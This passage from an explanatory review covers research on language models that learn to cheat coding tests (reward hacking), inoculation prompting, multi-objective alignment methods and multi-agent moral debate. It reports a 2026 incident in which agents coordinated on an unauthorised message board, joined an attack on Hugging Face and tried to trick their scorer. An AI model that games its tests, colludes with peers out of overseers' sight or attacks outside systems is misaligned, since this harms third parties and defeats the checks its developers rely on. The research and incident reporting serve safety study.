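The contaminated examples were enough to change what most of the larger models learned during reinforcement learning. After imitation, their cheating rates were still close to zero. The rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then rose to between 80% and 90% during reinforcement learning, and were over 96% in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1-8B had seen the same examples but almost never cheated, so such contamination does not always lead to cheating.

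Keeping only the examples that passed the tests could not remove the cheats, because the cheats passed too. A developer would need an independent check, such as a person reading a sample of the solutions or a second set of tests that the model cannot change.

In a further experiment with three smaller models, the researchers kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that contained cheating. With a larger share, the models started cheating sooner. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final cheating rate also rose, from about 19% when 5% of the examples contained cheating to roughly 45–52% when 10% or 20% did. The models' cheating also spread to other programming benchmarks. This spread was narrower than the one Anthropic reported, since the new tasks still involved coding.

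Later training can undo some damage, and the kind of data affects how much. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on either secure code or good health advice. Its misalignment score was 0.1% after training on secure code and 0.5% after training on health advice. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

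This fits the Anthropic finding that chat-style feedback repaired chat behaviour better than agentic behaviour. It supports that finding only indirectly, because the GPT-4o model had imitated insecure code rather than learned to cheat for a reward. Wang and colleagues warn that light fine-tuning may not repair other kinds of misalignment.

### How permission changed what the model learned

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested one remedy called inoculation prompting. They changed one line of the model's training instructions to say that cheating on these tasks was acceptable or even desirable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

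One explanation is that text written by people links cheating with other bad conduct. A model that learns to cheat against its instructions may become more like a character who would also lie or sabotage. If the model has permission to cheat, it is following instructions when it does so. The OpenAI research offers some support for this explanation. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature associated with morally questionable characters that became more active in a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made it misaligned.

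*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives another explanation, based on how much training has to change the model. Suppose a reward favours cheating 95% of the time and a model would normally cheat 5% of the time. Training has to raise the rate by 90 percentage points, and part of that change may carry over to other situations. If an instruction already makes the model cheat 90% of the time, training has to add only 5 points, so there is less change to carry over.

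A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), similarly suggests that the instruction reduces the pressure on the model to adopt a trait everywhere. Instructions worked only when their meaning matched the trait. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning and did not establish whether the method would work in reinforcement learning. The Anthropic study then tested this.

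The second paper raises the possibility that an inoculated model learns to show the trait only when something in the context triggers it, so a user might bring the trait back by giving an instruction like the one used in training. Inoculation also does not make the model solve the coding problems honestly, so a developer who wants working programs still has to repair the tests.

A later method puts the bad examples behind a made-up tag in an earlier stage of training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models learned from risky advice written in a distinctive style, such as German or Shakespearean English. The style carried over to other contexts but the misalignment was suppressed, so the models had not simply ignored the tagged material. Inoculation prompting still worked better overall.

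### A separate output for each objective

Inoculation changes how a model interprets one reward. A developer who trusts several conflicting rewards needs a way to combine them. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents MAHALO, a system that keeps the rewards partly separate.

The objectives share most of one language model, but each has its own final layer, or head, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word. The researchers trained each head on pairs of answers in which one was better by that head's objective. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely without first training a reward model. After training, the developer can use one head or a weighted sum of several heads' scores for each possible next word, and can change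 the weights without retraining.

The clearest test used examples in which the more helpful answer was the less honest one, or the reverse. Trained reward models scored the results:

| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| All pairs pooled, one head | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| Weighted objectives, one head | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| MAHALO, helpfulness head | 0.620 | 0.350 |
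| MAHALO, honesty head | 0.605 | 0.360 |
| MAHALO, equal mixture | 0.612 | 0.353 |

Pooling contradictory comparisons made the model worse by both standards, much as pooling the orchard participants' judgements had produced a network no better than guessing. The advantage over ordinary weighting was much smaller. The honesty figures are also scores from a trained model rather than direct checks of the answers, so a system might raise them just by sounding candid.

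For maths, training with MAHALO raised accuracy only from 71% to about 72–74%, but greatly increased scores for how engaging the explanations were. Another technique generated several versions of each step and used a learned scorer, trained partly on whether solutions turned out correct, to choose the best. This raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, but engagement fell from 0.51 to 0.46. Shen and colleagues conclude that precise, checkable rewards are most useful for guiding a model while it answers, and that subjective ones benefit more from training.

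### Steps that improve both objectives

Training methods can also handle conflict between objectives at each update of the model's parameters. A gradient shows how to change the parameters to improve one objective, and the gradients for two objectives can point in partly opposite directions. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, a method that adjusts the update when this happens. RACO trains the model on human comparisons through DPO, without a separate reward model.

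Suppose that a small step for helpfulness improves it by 1 and worsens harmlessness by 0.6, and that a step for harmlessness has the reverse effect. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the results are:

| Step | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.8 − 0.12 = +0.68 | 0.2 − 0.48 = −0.28 |
| Weighted sum plus 0.4 of the harmlessness step | 0.68 − 0.24 = +0.44 | −0.28 + 0.4 = +0.12 |

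The corrected step gives up some helpfulness so that both objectives improve. RACO limits the size of the correction relative to the original step. It also caps each objective's coefficient in the correction at the user's weight for that objective, because the uncapped version sometimes favoured the less important objective too strongly.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training settles only at points where no small step would improve every objective. These points are also stationary points of the ordinary weighted sum, so the weights still influence which compromise the model reaches. The correction mainly helps the model reach that compromise without needless losses during training.

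The researchers tested RACO on summaries and on answers to risky questions, using small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. In the safety test with helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, a GPT-5.1 judge instructed to put harmlessness first chose RACO's answers in 47–71% of comparisons with two other methods. RACO generally achieved a better trade-off, but when harmlessness had a high weight, some rival methods were slightly more harmless and much less helpful. A hospital might prefer a model trained with one of those methods for questions about overdoses, even though RACO's would do better on average.

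### Leaving some answers unranked

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, avoid trade-offs by refusing to compare some answers at all. Suppose that three programs face three tests:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| B | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| C | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A is better than C because it passes every test C passes and one more, a relation called Pareto dominance. Neither A nor C can be compared with B, which passes a test that both fail. A reward for passing all three tests would give every program 0, so the model would learn nothing from it. A reward for the number of tests passed would rank A above B. The researchers' method, POLPO, trains the model to rank A above C without ranking B against either.

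A high average pass rate can hide a persistent failure. In one experiment, programs had to label numbers divisible by 3, by 11 or by both. Partway through training, a model rewarded for its pass rate passed 98% of the checks on average but had only a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly. With POLPO, the chance was 99%. An average over moral tests could mislead in the same way if a model passed many easy cases but always failed a rare, serious one.

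The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. On a set of short Python problems, 67.9% of a 4-billion-parameter model's programs passed every test with POLPO, compared with 66.6% with the pass-rate reward. For a smaller model, the shares were 44.7% with POLPO and 42.5% with the pass-rate reward.

### Which methods faced moral conflicts

| Method | Closest test of moral conduct | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
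| MAHALO | Reward-model scores for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness | Maths and tutoring |
| RACO | Helpfulness and harmlessness of answers to risky questions | Summaries |
| POLPO | None | Coding, following instructions and maths |

The tests of MAHALO and RACO concerned what a model wrote. None of the three methods was tested in a situation like Anthropic's, in which a model with access to tools could cheat or damage someone's work. Yamashita and colleagues state that passing their checks does not guarantee a safe or fair response.

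Pareto ranking would also have trouble with the basic conflict in the coding studies. Suppose a developer adds an honesty check to the tests. A cheating program passes the tests and fails the honesty check, while an honest but unfinished program does the opposite. Neither dominates the other, so POLPO would learn nothing from comparing them. The developer has to decide that honesty takes priority over passing the tests.

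One way to express such a decision, described in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), is to maximise a main objective while keeping the others above set thresholds. A high enough threshold for honesty would rule out the cheating program however many tests it passed, but only if the honesty check caught the cheating, which the weak grader in OpenAI's experiment failed to do.

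## Language-model agents that respond to one another's judgments

When several language models work together, each reads what the others write, and a single objection from one can change what another does next. A grader, by contrast, changes a model's later conduct through training. Nobody has to turn the objection into a number, and the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, stay the same.

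### Influence through the context

A language model calculates the probability of each answer from its weights and its context, which is its input text. Training by reward changes the weights, while a message changes only the context.

Suppose the delivery robot runs on a language model and cuts through the garden 80% of the time. Another robot writes that the resident has complained about crushed flowers, and the probability drops to 10%. If the message disappears from the context, the probability returns to 80%. If a trainer had instead penalised the robot for crossing the garden until the probability fell to 10%, the robot would still mostly take the road the next day, even with no message in its context.

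A message can therefore work immediately and can include a reason, which a numerical rating such as −3 cannot. But its effect lasts only while the text remains in the context, unless a program stores the text and supplies it again later. Training still influences how readily a model defers to what it reads.

### A thousand disputes from Reddit

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) measures how often models change a moral judgement after reading another model's. It uses posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The 1,000 posts used were those on which commenters disagreed most, out of 3,272. A model could blame the poster, the other side, both or neither, or ask for more information.

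The debaters were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers told them to put finding the correct verdict first, and to change their minds if necessary but not just to reach agreement. In the simultaneous format, two models each gave a verdict and an explanation without seeing the other's. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and replied, for up to four rounds.

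| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

(With the share that agreed later, the paper's figures for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one is slightly wrong.)

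These percentages include the debates that ended at once, so they don't show how one-sided the others were. GPT and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 dilemmas. Gemini changed its verdict on 412 of them (89%), and GPT on six. The two eventually agreed on 290, and on at least 284 of those they settled on GPT's original verdict. GPT had initially cleared the poster in 85% of all cases, while Gemini had blamed the poster alone in 35%. Someone who saw only the final agreement could easily mistake GPT's leniency for a judgement both models shared.

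Some of these changes may not be due to persuasion. When the researchers ran the models alone, GPT repeated its first-round verdict about 85–87% of the time, Claude 71–78% and Gemini only 53–54%. The models that changed most in debate were also the least consistent alone, although the instructions for the two tasks differed. Asking each model to reconsider without showing it another model's answer would help separate persuasion from instability.

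### The advantage of speaking first

In the turn-taking format, the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving its own. Claude and GPT agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, but only 40% of the time when GPT did. GPT had almost never changed its verdict in the simultaneous debates, but it usually followed Claude's when it went second.

GPT seems to have been stubborn once it had answered and compliant before it had. Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated these tendencies with a statistical model that also allowed for each model's usual verdicts and for differences between dilemmas. The figures below show how much the odds of a verdict were multiplied in each case:

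| Model | It gave the verdict in the previous round | Another model gave it earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 8.31 | 9.20 |
| Claude | 4.39 | 1.03 |
| Gemini | 2.76 | 5.21 |

If a model would otherwise give a verdict 20% of the time, the probability rises to about 70% for GPT and 57% for Gemini after one other model has given that verdict in the same round. It stays at about 20% for Claude. For DeepSeek-V3.2, hearing a verdict roughly halved the odds of repeating it.

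When all three models took turns, nearly every debate ended in agreement, but the speaking order affected the verdict. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of the verdicts cleared the poster of blame. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. A developer who chose the order for convenience would therefore also influence whom the models blamed.

When the researchers told the models to prioritise agreement as much as correctness, Claude, Gemini and GPT all changed their verdicts more often in simultaneous debates, but GPT still changed its verdicts least often. The paper's text reports that agreement did not rise, but its table shows that failures to agree fell from 17.4% to 7.3% between GPT and Gemini, and from 9.4% to 6.2% between Claude and GPT. Telling the models to focus on convincing their opponent made failures to agree more common for every pair.

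Agents can also change their verdicts often without converging. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, changed its verdict in 45% of dilemmas but failed to reach agreement in 28–31%, partly because it kept switching.

### Did the models adopt each other's reasons?

A model could repeat another's verdict without accepting the reasons for it. To investigate, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had Gemini 2.5 Flash label up to five values in each explanation, from a list of 48 that included personal autonomy and empathy. They measured similarity as the number of values two explanations shared, divided by the number of distinct values across the two. If two explanations had five values each and shared three, they would score 3/7, or about 0.43.

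Similarity rose by 30–60% in simultaneous debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, compared with only 6–17% in those that never reached agreement. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT's emphasis on personal boundaries and autonomy after changing their verdicts.

This shows that the explanations changed along with the verdicts, but not that the reasons caused the change. A model that switches from blaming a guest to clearing her has to defend her, and would probably mention some of the same values even if it had switched only to agree. The researchers could test this by showing a model the other's verdict without an explanation, or with an explanation that supported a different verdict.

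The study also cannot show whether debate improved the judgements, because the researchers deliberately chose the most divisive disputes, which had no agreed answer.

### Norm entrepreneurs in a simulated café

In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) let agents persuade one another to follow norms over a longer period. Their ten agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and spent two simulated days around a café. Each had a written description of its personality, job, relationships and preferences. Some liked smoking in public or speaking loudly, and others objected.

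Three of the ten were norm entrepreneurs, agents that began with norms of their own and wanted others to adopt them. All three favoured not smoking indoors and being quiet in public, and two of them favoured tipping after meals. The other seven began with preferences but no stored norms. A norm could spread in four steps:

1. An agent notices behaviour that conflicts with one of its norms and decides whether to start a conversation. Norm entrepreneurs do so readily, while a shy ordinary agent might stay silent.
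2. The listener's language model looks for a norm in the conversation. It can also find one in the agent's thoughts about what it has seen.
3. The program checks that the norm fits the conversation or thought, is new, has the right type and does not contradict a norm the listener already holds.
4. If the norm passes, the program stores it as text and includes it in the prompts the agent uses to plan and act.

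All three norms spread in each of the five simulation runs. By the end of the second day, every agent had accepted and was following the rules on smoking and noise. Conflicts rose at first, as agents discovered their differences, and then almost disappeared.

One agent, a habitual smoker called Carlos, put out his cigarette when another customer complained, but lit up again in the café 12 minutes later. A norm entrepreneur then told him that smoking there was forbidden, and the program stored the rule. The next day Carlos followed it and reminded another smoker to do the same.

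Tipping took longer to spread. Five agents began in favor of it and five against, yet it prevailed in every run. Ren and colleagues attribute this largely to the norm entrepreneurs, two of whom supported tipping.

The program's checks may also have helped. In step 3, the program compares a new norm with the norms an agent has stored, not with the preferences in the agent's description. An ordinary agent that disliked tipping could therefore accept a rule in favour of it. The same check would then reject the opposite rule, which would give an advantage to whichever side spoke first. Running a version in which two of the three norm entrepreneurs opposed tipping would show how much the outcome depended on the entrepreneurs.

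### Stored rules, imitation and learning

Ren and colleagues measured acceptance by whether a norm was in an agent's database, and compliance by whether the agent's plans and actions followed it. Carlos did more than imitate, since he turned a complaint into a general rule and later applied it to someone else. But the program had put the rule in his prompt with an instruction to take it into account. His good conduct on the second day shows that a language model can follow a written rule it received from another agent. His weights had not changed, so if the program deleted the rule and his memories of the conversations, he would presumably smoke indoors again.

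The norms were also familiar. A model trained on human writing has already learned that people object to smoking in cafés, so a reminder may be enough. The arbitrary norms in *NormGym* were a harder test because newcomers had to discover rules they could not have known in advance. Carlos also gave up very little by following the rule. Breaking it earned him no points, unlike eating a taboo berry, so the simulation does not show whether he would have followed the rule if breaking it had been rewarded.

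Thirty people also rated whether the agents' outputs made sense given their inputs, with an average score of 5.63 out of 7. A high score means that the program worked as intended, but it is little evidence of whether the resulting norms were good. Ren and colleagues warn that harmful norms could also arise in such societies.

### Peer influence in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents influenced one another on a much larger scale and with real consequences. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with reduced safeguards, on tasks that each agent was supposed to attempt alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an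 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR thought that their main motive was to understand how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

The messages affected what agents did. Agents took assignments from one another, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but one of these reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." Peers could also hold an agent back. One agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering.

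METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model detected an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, an assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help peers in 21. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, the group mostly gave agents information and a plan for something they already wanted, and fewer were motivated by loyalty to peers.

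Agents can also behave similarly without influencing one another much. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model, and many faced tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Such agents might well reach the same conclusion separately. METR's data covered agents that had used the message board, so it includes no matched group of isolated agents.

METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it believes the unauthorised communication generalised from training in which agents were allowed to work together. OpenAI also found that severe cases became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model. This fits the explanation, but the run also rewarded some forms of cheating, so sharing answers could have spread because it helped agents cheat. OpenAI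 could test these two explanations by training otherwise identical models with and without the cooperative tasks.

### Peers' approval as a training reward

Neither the debates nor the café simulation trained a model. To find out whether peers' approval can teach a model something lasting, researchers would have to use that approval as the reward and then test the model with no peers present.

The debate results suggest how such training could go wrong. Suppose a model earned 1 point whenever its verdict matched GPT-4.1's. In its debates with Claude, GPT-4.1 cleared the poster in 78.8% of its first-round verdicts, so a model that cleared everyone without reading the posts would earn a point that often. Claude, which did read them, matched GPT-4.1 only 66.1% of the time, which means the reward would favour the model that had stopped making moral judgements.

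Letting GPT answer second would make the reward even less informative. GPT agreed with Claude nearly 90% of the time after seeing its verdict, so Claude would earn a point for almost any verdict it gave. To avoid this, peers would have to commit to their verdicts before seeing the model's. Researchers would also need a standard other than peer agreement to tell whether the model's judgement had improved.
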